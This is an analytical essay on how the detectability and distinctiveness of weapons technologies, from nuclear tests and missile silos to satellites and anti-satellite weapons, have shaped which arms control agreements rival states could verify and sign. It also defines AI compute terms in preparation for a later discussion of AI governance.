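# How the physical legibility of a technology shapes whether it can be controlled by agreement

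## What an arms agreement needs to see

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear weapons tests. The Soviet Union offered to let foreign inspectors in three times a year, and the United States asked for seven visits. The treaty they signed with Britain that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground.

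Each number was a government's political judgement of how much doubt it could accept, not a technical expert's figure (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). The doubt arose because foreign instruments register an underground explosion mainly as a tremor, which seismologists could not always tell from an earthquake. In the other three environments, both governments thought their existing detection systems could police a ban, according to the U.S. Department of State's history of the talks, *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*. So the line between banned and permitted tests followed a physical difference in how detectable they were. Why should such facts, about rock or metal or the size of a factory, affect what diplomats can sign?

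### Why rivals sign, and what they fear

An arms control agreement is a deal in which states that might fight each other accept limits on their weapons or forces. The usual definition comes from the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who in 1961 applied the term to all military cooperation between "potential enemies" that aims to make war less likely, less violent if it comes, or less costly to prepare for. Vaynman adopts this definition in *Enemies in Agreement* and includes limits on the number or type of weapons, on where troops and weapons may be, and on how states may use them, as well as precautions against accidental war and surprise attack. Vaynman counts about 225 agreements since 1713, including terms that victors imposed on the losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles. By this count, arms control is only somewhat more common than war between states.

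Governments enter arms talks with mixed motives. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side, and finds all three motives in the Nixon administration's negotiation of a single treaty in 1972. But even hostile rivals share one reason to sign, which is to save money. If two states each add a hundred missiles, both have spent money and neither has gained on the other. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) put the world's military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2% of world output, and argue that states could in principle negotiate the same balance of power and keep the money.

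What stops them, on the obvious account, is fear of secret cheating. A state that keeps its word while its rival quietly arms may end up worse off than if it had signed nothing. Coe and Vaynman build a model of this fear, in which one state is tempted to arm and the other watches from outside with its own intelligence services. In each period the tempted state can spend an amount k on a secret programme, which succeeds with probability λ. If the programme fails, the watcher still detects the attempt with probability τ. A deal can hold only if

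δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here S is the surplus from the deal, which is what remains to be shared after each side receives what it would get without one. G is how much more the cheat gets by becoming newly armed than by being caught and punished, and δ discounts the future. The left-hand side is the reward the cheat could lose, weighted by the chance of losing it, and the right-hand side is the expected gain from cheating.

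If a secret programme has a one-in-ten chance of success and outsiders can detect no failed attempts, the weight on S is 0.1. If they can detect half of the failed attempts, the weight rises to 0.55. The expected penalty is then five and a half times as large, so the deal can hold under a much stronger temptation to cheat. This result depends on assuming that everyone learns at once when a secret programme succeeds and that there are no false alarms. A real weapon might stay hidden after it is finished, which would make cheating more attractive. The test ban negotiators had to expect false alarms, since any earthquake in the wrong place might look like a bomb.

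### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Ifft, in *Witness for the Prosecution*, distinguishes monitoring, verification and enforcement, although people often use "verification" for everything that happens after an agreement is signed. Monitoring is gathering data that bear on an obligation. Verification is judging, at the political level, whether a party is complying. Enforcement covers the incentives for compliance and the sanctions for noncompliance.

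This difference shows in inspectors' working rules. A team in the field may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", because that judgement may depend on intelligence the team has never seen. The difference also shows in the case of North Korea. In 2003 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, reported the country's non-compliance to the UN Security Council. Detection had worked well enough, but the Council had taken no action by the time Ifft wrote. UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that verification cannot replace enforcement.

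A government can't be certain that others are complying with an agreement, and UNIDIR considers certainty unnecessary, since even a modest chance of exposure can deter cheating. The handbook's test is whether the system has a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time for the others to act. American and Soviet negotiators worked to much the same standard from the 1970s on (Podvig and Woolf, 2019, *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*). Paul Nitze, who had advised President Reagan on arms control, told the Senate in 1988 that a new missile treaty gave him "high confidence, not perfect confidence". How much evidence a government needs depends on its relations with the other parties. Allies may settle for very little, while enemies can read even a small or accidental breach as a threat. It also depends on the risks of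 having no treaty. During the test ban debate, the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, accepted that a treaty carried some risk but held that having none carried more (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*).

Governments gather much of their evidence from a distance, using their own satellites, aircraft, ground stations and listening posts without entering the other state's territory. Treaties call these "national technical means". According to SIPRI's *Verification*, a study from the Stockholm peace research institute, the phrase first appeared in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. Article XII, in the text held by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, allows each side to watch the other with its own means and forbids interfering with the other's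 means or using deliberate concealment to defeat them. The phrase is also a euphemism. UNIDIR notes that it can cover every source a state has, including intelligence agencies, and that negotiators have tended to avoid defining it.

Some on-site inspections follow a schedule that the host knows in advance, and others come at short notice so that there is less time to hide anything. Challenge inspections, which one party requests because it suspects another of a violation, are the contentious kind. Inspection "anytime, anywhere" hardly exists in practice, because treaties restrict where inspectors may go, how long they may stay and what instruments they may carry. Hosts have reason to insist on these limits, since inspectors also see things unrelated to the treaty. Coe and Vaynman regard that exposure as the main obstacle to arms control.

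### Legibility and its three parts

How much a government can learn by either route depends on what it is looking for. Legibility is how easily outsiders can tell from physical evidence what a state has or is doing, and it has three parts.

An object or activity is observable if outsiders can detect it without the owner's help. Neighbours can see the smoke from a garden bonfire, for example, but cannot detect a card game in the back room.

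Distinctiveness is how easily outsiders can tell the forbidden use of a technology from the permitted one. Anyone can see that a cyclist on a motorway is breaking the rules, but a motorist with a suspended licence looks like every other motorist. Low distinctiveness is common in arms control because so much technology is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications.

An activity's physical footprint is the materials, buildings, equipment, energy, people and time it needs. A bakery needs flour deliveries, large ovens and staff who work at night, while a novelist needs little more than a table. An outsider could work out a good deal about what the bakery does from its deliveries and electricity bill.

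These properties often go together, since big things tend to be easy to see, but not always. A factory inside a mountain has a large footprint and low observability, although lorry traffic can reveal it. A vial of smallpox virus is highly distinctive, because a laboratory test will identify it and hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to own one, but it fits in a pocket and satellites can't detect it.

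In the opposite case, an object is in plain view but its purpose is open to argument. This caused one of the longer disputes of the Cold War. The ABM Treaty required large early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country, facing outward, so that they could not guide a defence of the interior. In the early 1980s the United States detected a radar being built near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that met neither condition. Nobody disputed that it was there, but Soviet officials maintained that it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. They also suggested a definition of the country's "periphery" that would have included the site. Podvig and Woolf judge that it was clearly an early-warning radar and a violation, though one of doubtful military value, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach. Better pictures would not have ended the argument much sooner, because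 the two sides disagreed about the radar's function and the wording of the treaty.

Money does not always make it possible to tell a restricted activity from something that resembles it. By 1976 the US government had spent more than $300 million over a decade trying to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. It still could not do so in many cases, according to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, and it kept asking for inspections.

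### The argument in four steps

The case for thinking that legibility matters to diplomacy runs as follows.

1. States accept a limit on their own arms only if they have enough confidence that the others will keep to it.
2. Between rivals, that confidence needs evidence.
3. The physical properties of a technology set the cost of the evidence, in money, in access and in secrets given away.
4. So the physical properties of a technology shape which limits states can agree on.

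Physical legibility shapes whether a technology can be controlled by agreement, but it does not determine it, because politics also matters. Podvig and Woolf conclude from three disputes over US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties that the chance of settling them often depended more on political considerations than on technical ones. They also report that most experts think relations between Washington and Moscow improved before the big reductions in missiles. Vaynman attributes the timing of agreements, and the amount of monitoring in them, to upheavals in a rival's domestic politics, which make a government less sure of its old assumptions about that rival. These findings are consistent with the four steps, provided that physical facts limit the options and governments choose among them for political reasons. It would count heavily against the argument if states regularly signed and kept serious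 limits on things they had no way of checking, or regularly failed to agree when checking was easy and both sides wanted a deal.

Negotiators can also redraw a limit to fit the evidence available. In 1963 they narrowed a test ban by leaving out underground tests. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 they widened the limit instead, and the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of ground-launched missiles. UNIDIR reports that a total ban appealed partly because it was easier to check. An inspector who finds a banned missile has found a violation, without having to work out whether it exceeds a permitted number. The ban made violations easier to recognise without any change to the missiles, so distinctiveness depends partly on the technology and partly on the rule.

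The later sections test each step, first on nuclear, space, chemical, biological and cyber weapons and then on artificial intelligence.

### The terms needed for AI

A modern AI system is built around a model, a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training is the computation that produces the model by repeatedly adjusting the weights until the outputs improve. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training.

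Both kinds of computation use specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres, buildings with the power supply, cooling and cabling to keep them running together. "Compute" means either this hardware or the work it does. Engineers count the work in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take one H100 about 3,000 years, or 10,000 of them nearly four months, if every chip ran continuously at full speed. Because chips differ, analysts often state a stock of them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total computing power.

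A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a training run or a facility falls under a rule. Daley works through a hypothetical pact in which the United States and China would declare any training run above a set threshold in advance and open it to monitoring.

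## Observability: missiles and nuclear tests seen from outside

Observability depends on both the object and the sensor. On 19 September 1957 the United States carried out Rainier, a small explosion under the Nevada desert and the first nuclear test deep enough to trap all its radioactive debris. Aircraft could detect earlier tests by collecting debris from the air, but a test like Rainier left them nothing to collect. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that a few years later American researchers found seismometers, which record tremors, to be five or ten times more sensitive in deep boreholes. Outsiders could then detect smaller explosions, even though the explosions themselves had not changed.

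Detection also depends on knowing where and when to look. The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that seismometers had detected the Rainier test no more than 250 miles (about 400 km) away. After scientists protested, it raised the figure to 3,700 km, because a station in Alaska had recorded the explosion. But the Alaskan record for that day contained many other signals of about the same size, so a seismologist who did not know the time of the test would have had little reason to pick it out.

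Satellite analysts can monitor a known missile base more easily than they can find a hidden one. They can check a known base by comparing this month's photograph with last month's, but finding a hidden one means searching a whole country without ever being sure that they have finished. In 1976 American intelligence officers were following the Soviet Union's removal of old missile launchers site by site. The CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction* lists the removal of 59 launchers as fully or essentially complete, with work under way at sites with another 49. Yet a few years later, in *The Fateful Illusions of SALT II*, a critic of arms control wrote that nobody in the West knew how many more missiles lay hidden in the Soviet Union.

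### Why the SALT agreements counted launchers

In May 1972, after two and a half years of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty and an Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. The Interim Agreement barred both sides from building new silos for intercontinental missiles or making old ones "significantly" larger, and it capped each side's missile submarines and their launch tubes. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the agreement did not cover bombers or address the number of warheads. It also did not limit missiles in storage.

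A missile silo is a large concrete shaft that takes excavation, heavy machinery and a long time to build. Satellites can therefore photograph the site repeatedly before the silo is ready, and the finished silo can't be moved. It is also hard to mistake for anything civilian, whereas the missile inside it resembles a satellite launcher. Satellites can't see a warhead under a missile's nose cone or a spare missile stored in a shed.

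Both governments wanted limits they could check without entering each other's territory. According to the State Department history in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, intensive research had gone into finding such limits. The Congressional Research Service (1982) judged that the negotiators limited launchers, rather than missiles or warheads, partly because of what each side could monitor.

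In *The SALT Process*, a critic objected to this choice on the grounds that a launcher is only a hole in the ground and warheads are what kill people. American satellites could still count silos, but the number of silos was a good guide to a country's striking power only while each silo held one missile of a known kind, and it soon became less reliable. The United States and the Soviet Union both fitted missiles with several warheads, each aimed at its own target, so their forces grew without new silos. The Soviet Union also put a much larger missile, the SS-19, into slightly enlarged silos made for the older SS-11. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that this got around safeguards the United States thought it had obtained.

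Reloading was a further worry because a silo that can fire twice is as useful as two that can fire only once. SALT II, signed in 1979, banned systems for "rapid reload" without defining the term. American officials informally took it to mean reloading in under 24 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* (1980). A congressional panel had already warned that two new Soviet missiles made reloading possible.

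Mobile missiles are harder to count. If a satellite photographs a missile lorry on Monday and one 200 km away on Thursday, an analyst may not be able to tell whether it is the same lorry. In the 1970s the US government held that any mobile launchers must stand in the open, on lorries or railway wagons, so that satellites could see them. Later treaties eased the problem partly through features that owners added to make their weapons easier to count.

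Sea-launched cruise missiles are even harder to monitor. A cruise missile is a small pilotless jet that a crew can keep below deck or inside a submarine, and a nuclear one can look just like a conventional one from outside. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the START treaty on long-range weapons in 1991, they left these missiles out and instead exchanged yearly declarations of their plans, without inspections. A contributor to The New York Review of Books thought that the earlier SALT I agreement had probably given the United States some incentive to go ahead with cruise missiles, because it covered only ballistic missile launchers.

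### How seismologists recognise an explosion

An underground explosion sends out several kinds of wave. The fastest, the P-wave, travels deep through the Earth much as sound travels through air. Seismologists compare its arrival times at several stations to work out where it began. Slower surface waves spread along the ground. Earthquakes also produce both kinds, so detecting a tremor is easier than identifying its cause.

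When Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva in the summer of 1958, they had one method for telling underground nuclear tests from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and the ground at some stations should first move down. The experts recommended a system of about 170 monitoring posts, which they expected to identify 90% of tremors equal to an explosion of five kilotons or more (a kiloton is the force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT). Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the remaining 20 to 100 tremors each year.

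The experts' data on underground nuclear explosions came from one test, Rainier. The United States carried out more underground tests that October. Background noise often hid the first movement of the ground, and explosions seemed to cause weaker tremors than the experts had assumed, so many more earthquakes could be mistaken for a bomb. In 1959 the US Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that the Soviet Union and China would have 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could tell from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s, according to Richards and Zavales, seismologists understood the true number to be about zero.

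Part of the error lay in the conversion from the size of a tremor to the size of a bomb. Romney apparently used the relation

m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y

where m is the magnitude of the tremor and Y is the explosive yield in kilotons. In early 1960 both sides were prepared to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which by this formula means about 19 kilotons. But rock varies from place to place, both in how much of an explosion's energy it turns into waves and in how well it carries them. For the main Soviet test site, in what is now Kazakhstan, researchers later found

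m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

so that magnitude 4.75 corresponds to only 2.5 kilotons. A Soviet test was therefore much easier to detect than American officials believed. The sensor in this pairing includes what its users know about the ground.

The best way to tell explosions from earthquakes came too late for the negotiators. In the early 1960s several seismologists noticed that explosions produce weak surface waves. A comparison of explosions and earthquakes in Nevada, completed in 1971, found that when the two produced P-waves of the same size, the earthquake's surface waves were on average more than six times larger. The difference remained even for small tremors. In later work, Sykes and colleagues could rule out 90% of tremors of magnitude 4.5 or more as explosions because they began too deep in the Earth or too far out at sea, and could identify the rest from their surface waves.

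Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismology had reached the standard the US government wanted in 1963. Yet the government was still requesting inspections in 1976. This would make sense if the remaining difficulty was with smaller tremors, since governments tend to ask for a lower threshold once they can meet the old one. A state might also try to weaken or disguise a test's signal, and experts have argued since 1959 about how well that would work.

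### Where the 1963 treaty drew its line

As early as April 1959, President Eisenhower proposed a ban covering only the nuclear tests he considered "policeable", those in the ocean and in the atmosphere up to 50 km. An explosion in the air can be detected by its sound, radio waves and radioactive debris, and one in the ocean by its sound, which travels far in water. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, rejected the offer, replying that all tests were policeable.

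The two sides negotiated over inspections for the next four years. The United States reduced its demand from 20 inspections a year to seven as estimates of the number of unidentified Soviet tremors fell. But Khrushchev objected to having any inspectors on Soviet soil. In his memoirs, which Burr and Montford quote, he wrote that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". When the last round of talks opened in Moscow in July 1963, he withdrew his earlier offer of two or three visits, according to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The negotiators then left underground tests out of the treaty, which has no verification provisions, and finished in ten days.

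Two facts complicate the claim that observability decided the terms of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. The treaty banned tests in outer space, even though a Pentagon panel under Paul Nitze had judged in 1962 that they would be difficult to detect. Public anger about fallout had also been growing since 1954, when debris from an American test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat. Fallout made tests in the atmosphere both easy to detect and unpopular, so the treaty alone can't show which mattered more. The dispute over inspections is better evidence of observability's influence, because Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, all apparently favoured a complete ban and failed to get one.

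The negotiators of the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground tests partly because their advisers had underestimated how well outsiders could identify them from seismic data. The nuclear powers then carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades, about one a week.

### The network for a complete ban

Scientists kept preparing for a complete test ban while diplomats could not agree on one. On 22 July 1976, after a Swedish proposal, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts (Console, *The GSE Story*). Its members, mostly seismologists from both sides of the Cold War, spent 20 years working out how national stations could pool their data. They tested the system in three worldwide exercises, the last of which began full operation in January 1995. By then, seismic monitoring was the best developed of the methods under discussion,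 and Ringdal (1996) gives the group much of the credit.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996 and bans all nuclear explosions. Its monitoring network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The CTBTO, the organisation preparing to run the treaty, had certified 293 of the stations and 14 of the laboratories by the end of 2025 (*Annual Report 2025*, 2026).

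| Method | What the stations record | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Waves through the ground | 170 | 155 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the ocean | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low-pitched sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and gases | 80 | 73 |

The first three methods locate an explosion but do not show that it was nuclear, because a large enough charge of ordinary explosive makes the same kinds of waves. Radioactive material can confirm that the explosion was nuclear if any escapes from the ground.

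According to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026), the network can detect explosions of about 0.5 kilotons or more, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. It has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, including the first and smallest in 2006. In 1958 the experts in Geneva had hoped to identify explosions reliably at about 5 kilotons, ten times the network's detection threshold.

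Even so, the treaty has not entered into force. All 44 states listed in its annex must ratify it first, and nine ratifications are missing: those of the United States, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran, Egypt, North Korea and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Until all nine states ratify, nobody can demand a short-notice inspection, as the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) points out. Inspectors can only rehearse, and in November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were in Namibia looking for evidence of an imaginary test, Floyd said in the Kommersant interview *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026).

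Better detection therefore made it possible to negotiate a complete test ban, but did not bring the ban into force. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) argues that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have always been political, although technology has limited it too. States have followed the treaty more widely than they have ratified it. Only North Korea has carried out an acknowledged nuclear test since the late 1990s.

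### Catching enough cheating, early enough

Analysts monitoring a test ban can mistake an innocent event for a violation, which is a false alarm, or they can miss a real violation. With the same instruments, they can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. In 1960 Soviet negotiators proposed exempting any tremor that started more than 60 km down from inspection, which would have spared analysts many false alarms. The next year the United States exploded a three-kiloton device 350 metres underground in New Mexico. Analysts used the seismic records to estimate its depth and got about 130 km, so the Soviet rule would have exempted it from inspection.

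After two tremors in northern Iran in late 2024, people on social media claimed that Iran had tested a bomb, but the CTBTO's analysts found that the tremors were entirely consistent with earthquakes. Suspicions about very small explosions are harder to settle. In February 2026 Floyd responded to reports of possible nuclear tests on 22 June 2020, with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. The CTBTO's network had found nothing that looked like a nuclear test at that time, but such an explosion could fall below its detection threshold. Floyd told reporters in April that his organisation was "way less confident" about explosions that small, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet. Inspectors might resolve such a case if the treaty were in force. President Trump has told the Pentagon to begin testing "on an equal basis" with Russia and China, claiming without evidence that both have carried out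 very small tests.

A monitor only has to catch militarily significant cheating in time for a response. The US congressman Les Aspin defended SALT II on this ground in *The Verification of the SALT II Agreement* (1979), arguing that American surveillance could detect any Soviet attempt to gain a significant military advantage by cheating. The Soviet Union had about 1,400 missiles in silos in the 1970s, so a few more hidden ones would have changed little. Hundreds more might have mattered, but their silos would have taken so long to build that the United States would probably have had time to respond.

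By the same reasoning, the inspection numbers of 1963 look less important than they seemed. By 1962 better records had cut the American estimate of unidentified Soviet tremors above magnitude 4.75 to between 10 and 15 a year. Suppose that one of 12 such tremors is a secret test, that inspectors choose which to visit at random, and that they always recognise a test site. Three visits would find the test 25% of the time, and seven would find it 58% of the time. But a state developing a new warhead would probably need several tests. If three of the 12 tremors were tests, three visits would find at least one 62% of the time, and seven visits 95% of the time.

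With 100 unidentified tremors instead of 12, seven visits would catch one of the three tests only 20% of the time. So three inspections with good seismology would have been more useful than seven with poor seismology. Inspectors could also do better than choosing at random by considering where each tremor occurred. Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev that an unidentified tremor in a region that does not usually have earthquakes would be "a highly suspicious event".

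People can disagree about how large a violation must be to matter. In 1962, Nitze's panel estimated that the proposed monitoring system could detect explosions as small as 1.5 to 3 kilotons in the kind of rock found at the Nevada test site. Nitze thought the Soviet Union could still study most of the important principles of weapon design with tests too small to detect. If so, the system would have met a technical standard but still missed cheating that mattered. Monitors had plenty of time to detect a new missile silo because silos took so long to build. They have much less time when the forbidden step is quick, and discovering a violation later can't undo what a weapon designer can learn from a single successful test.

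## Distinctiveness: rockets, satellites and anti-satellite weapons

Radar can track a satellite, and anyone who knows its orbit can predict where it will be tomorrow, but its purpose is harder to determine. A craft that can dock with another satellite to refuel it can also wreck it, and its approach looks much the same in both cases. Such a craft is highly observable but not very distinctive. Seismologists in the 1950s had a milder form of this problem. They could not identify every tremor, but each one was either an earthquake or an explosion. A docking craft can either refuel a satellite or wreck it, and its owner may not have decided which it will do.

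### Four sources of distinctiveness

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, call this property distinguishability and divide it into four attributes, one of which is a technology's physical properties. For example, battleships carried heavy armour and large guns that no cargo ship had, while some germs that could serve as weapons are microscopic and also have peaceful uses.

Another attribute is the development pathway, or how much the military and civilian versions of a technology share designs, machines and factories. After the First World War, the victors sent inspectors into German factories to identify the machines intended especially for making weapons. But many machines could do both military and civilian work, and Rheinmetall made artillery under the guise of railway work.

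A technology's deployment pattern, or where and how its owners use it, can also reveal its purpose. Early spy satellites often flew over the poles, because the Earth turns beneath such an orbit and each pass covers new territory. Some peaceful satellites flew there too, so a polar orbit was only a clue to a satellite's purpose. Finally, Vaynman and Volpe consider how quickly a technology can be converted to another use. An early weather satellite in a fixed orbit could not readily become a spy satellite, let alone a weapon. A satellite that can steer up to others could become a weapon as soon as its controllers chose a target.

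Vaynman and Volpe weigh the four attributes and then grade each technology as either high or low, so the grades rely heavily on their judgement. But their list shows that distinctiveness depends only partly on physics. Governments choose where to base their missiles and whether to build them alongside space rockets, and those choices began to change during the 1960s.

### How missiles and space rockets grew apart

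A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead to another continent. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a modified R-7 missile in October 1957, and the United States later put its Mercury capsules into orbit on modified Atlas missiles. American analysts wrote in a December 1962 intelligence estimate, quoted by Vaynman and Volpe, that the Soviet space and missile programmes "used the same boosters and launching facilities". According to a 1973 estimate, extracted in The Black Vault's *National Intelligence Estimate*, early Soviet space programmes had relied entirely on boosters developed as ballistic missiles.

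In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze their long-range and medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels. Because space rockets and missiles shared hardware, a state could stockpile space rockets and convert them into missiles later, which made the freeze hard to check. American officials therefore wanted each country to declare the factories where it made missiles and space boosters, to say how many boosters it planned to build and why, and to let inspectors look at every rocket before launch. The plan did not limit the number of space boosters either country could build.

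The Soviet Union refused the inspections, and the freeze never took effect. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this largely to the shared hardware, but their account also gives two other explanations. The Soviet Union was behind in missiles and expected to catch up soon, so a freeze would have kept it behind. Officials in Washington also privately doubted the inspections they were proposing. Inspectors checking limits on re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere, might have learned American warhead secrets, and the officials decided that such inspections were not in the country's interest.

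So the freeze might have failed even if missiles and space rockets had looked nothing alike. The details of the American plan are better evidence that distinctiveness mattered. The United States did not want to limit space rockets, and would have had little reason to inspect them if it could have told them apart from missiles.

Over the next few years the two kinds of rocket became less alike because their users needed different things. A missile has to survive an attack and launch at short notice in any weather. Both governments therefore moved their missiles from open pads into silos in remote areas, and the Soviet Union later put some on lorries. Many missiles also used solid fuel, which can stay in the rocket until it is needed. A space launcher has to lift heavy loads but can wait for a clear day. Launchers grew larger, mostly still used liquid fuel, and spent days on well-known pads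 among gantries and support vehicles. The SALT negotiators found missile lorries harder to count than silos, but the lorries made missiles more distinctive because neither superpower's civilian space programme needed such vehicles.

In 1971 American analysts could easily tell Soviet missiles from space launchers. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the analysts explained in that year's estimate that more "complicated" space missions had required the Soviet Union to build new boosters and launch facilities, separate from its missile force. By then the SALT talks were under way, and the United States had stopped demanding inspections.

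### Better cameras or different rockets

Vaynman and Volpe claim that this change happened independently of improvements in monitoring. They argue against research that credits better spy satellites with making the 1970s agreements possible, including Coe and Vaynman's paper on why arms control is so rare.

The 1962 estimate supports them on one point. The United States already had spy satellites, and its analysts believed they had identified the major facilities of the Soviet space programme, but they could not separate those facilities from the missile programme. A sharper photograph of a shared booster on a shared pad would not have helped much, because the programmes differed in what the booster would carry.

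But a silo's distinctive appearance helps only if the other side can see it. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that the differences became clearer as satellites improved. Richelson (2015), who collects the declassified estimates in *U.S. Intelligence and the Soviet Space Program*, finds that they reflect both a growing Soviet programme and a growing American ability to monitor it. The analysts of 1971 had better pictures and a subject that was easier to identify, and the estimates alone can't show how much each contributed. Both were probably necessary, because the United States needed satellites to count the silos, and without silos those satellites would have kept photographing rockets whose purpose was unclear. The Soviet Union had also largely caught up in missiles by then, which removed one of its reasons for refusing a freeze.

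The difference between missiles and space rockets may now be shrinking in other countries. Iran launched a satellite from a mobile launcher in 2020 and tested a solid-fuelled satellite rocket in 2022, and China has also launched satellites from mobile launchers. But outsiders have so far been able to tell civilian launches from military ones, and turning a space rocket into a long-range missile would still take considerable work.

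A technology that became less distinctive while monitoring continued to improve would be a better test of the two explanations. Satellites did just that.

### A ban on orbital bombs without inspectors

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit, but it has no verification system. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the lack of one to the distinctiveness of early satellites, and American analysts were good at working out what Soviet satellites were for. The Soviet Union gave many of them the uninformative name Cosmos, but Richelson describes how analysts could learn a lot from their orbits, their launch sites and even Soviet press announcements.

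Vaynman and Volpe quote an American document of December 1966 on orbital bombs: "it would be extremely difficult to conceal such a program". A longer extract in The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?* shows that the officials meant a large force of orbiting weapons and its supporting activities. They thought a single bomb would not upset the strategic balance. In February 1967 other officials wrote that the United States could very easily detect any satellite in low orbit, but might be unable to identify a disguised weapon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, had already warned that the country could not verify whether such weapons were in orbit, but they still accepted the treaty.

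The US government therefore relied on being able to catch cheating on a scale that mattered, the standard that Aspin later applied to SALT II. It had other reasons to do without inspectors. Missiles could deliver warheads more cheaply and effectively than satellites, so neither side had much to gain by cheating. An orbital bomb would have been useful mainly for frightening people, which it could not do if it were kept secret. American officials also feared that if they asked to inspect Soviet launches, the Soviet Union would demand to inspect launches carrying American spy satellites. The Space Review reports that American negotiators had instructions to abandon the talks if access to satellites became a requirement.

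In November 1967, less than a year after the treaty was signed, McNamara announced that the Soviet Union had tested a missile designed to put a warhead into orbit and bring it down before it completed a full orbit. He argued that the tests did not break the treaty, because they had carried no warhead and had not completed an orbit, and because the treaty did not ban development. Some members of Congress disagreed. As with the radar at Krasnoyarsk, the dispute was only about whether the agreed facts amounted to a violation. The Space Review attributes the lenient reading mainly to the United States' other needs, above all for Soviet help in finishing a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

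### Why talks on anti-satellite weapons failed

During the 1970s it became harder to tell what a spacecraft was for. A single satellite could now do several jobs from the same orbit, and some, such as the Global Positioning System satellites, came to serve both soldiers and civilians. The Soviet Union was regularly docking spacecraft with its Salyut space stations, and the United States was building the Space Shuttle, a reusable crewed spacecraft. A craft that can rendezvous with a space station can also rendezvous with an enemy's satellite, with little or no conversion. Some Soviet analysts even feared that the Shuttle might drop a nuclear bomb on Moscow.

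Missiles became easy to recognise between 1962 and 1971. Spacecraft lost much of their distinctiveness between the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the first talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1978. Each change took about a decade, less than the lifetime of many treaties.

The Soviet Union tested anti-satellite weapons from 1968 to 1971 and resumed testing in 1976. President Carter proposed limits the next year, and the two sides held three rounds of talks between June 1978 and June 1979. Soviet negotiators often asked to add the Shuttle to the list of banned weapons. The Americans replied that they would not use it as a weapon, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviet Union to verify this. The Americans also worried about weapons hidden on Soviet satellites.

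The third round ended on 15 June 1979 without an agreement. Three days later Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed SALT II. The same governments could agree on missiles but not on anti-satellite weapons. Their sensors and the state of their relations were the same in both cases, so neither can explain the difference, which strongly supports Vaynman and Volpe's argument.

However, the two sides' unequal weapons programmes might account for it. The United States considered the Soviet anti-satellite weapon ready for use, while its own, which was potentially more capable, had not yet flown. A permanent ban on tests might have left the United States permanently behind. *ASAT Arms Control*, a 1985 history by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, treats this imbalance as a substantial obstacle. The talks never resumed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979.

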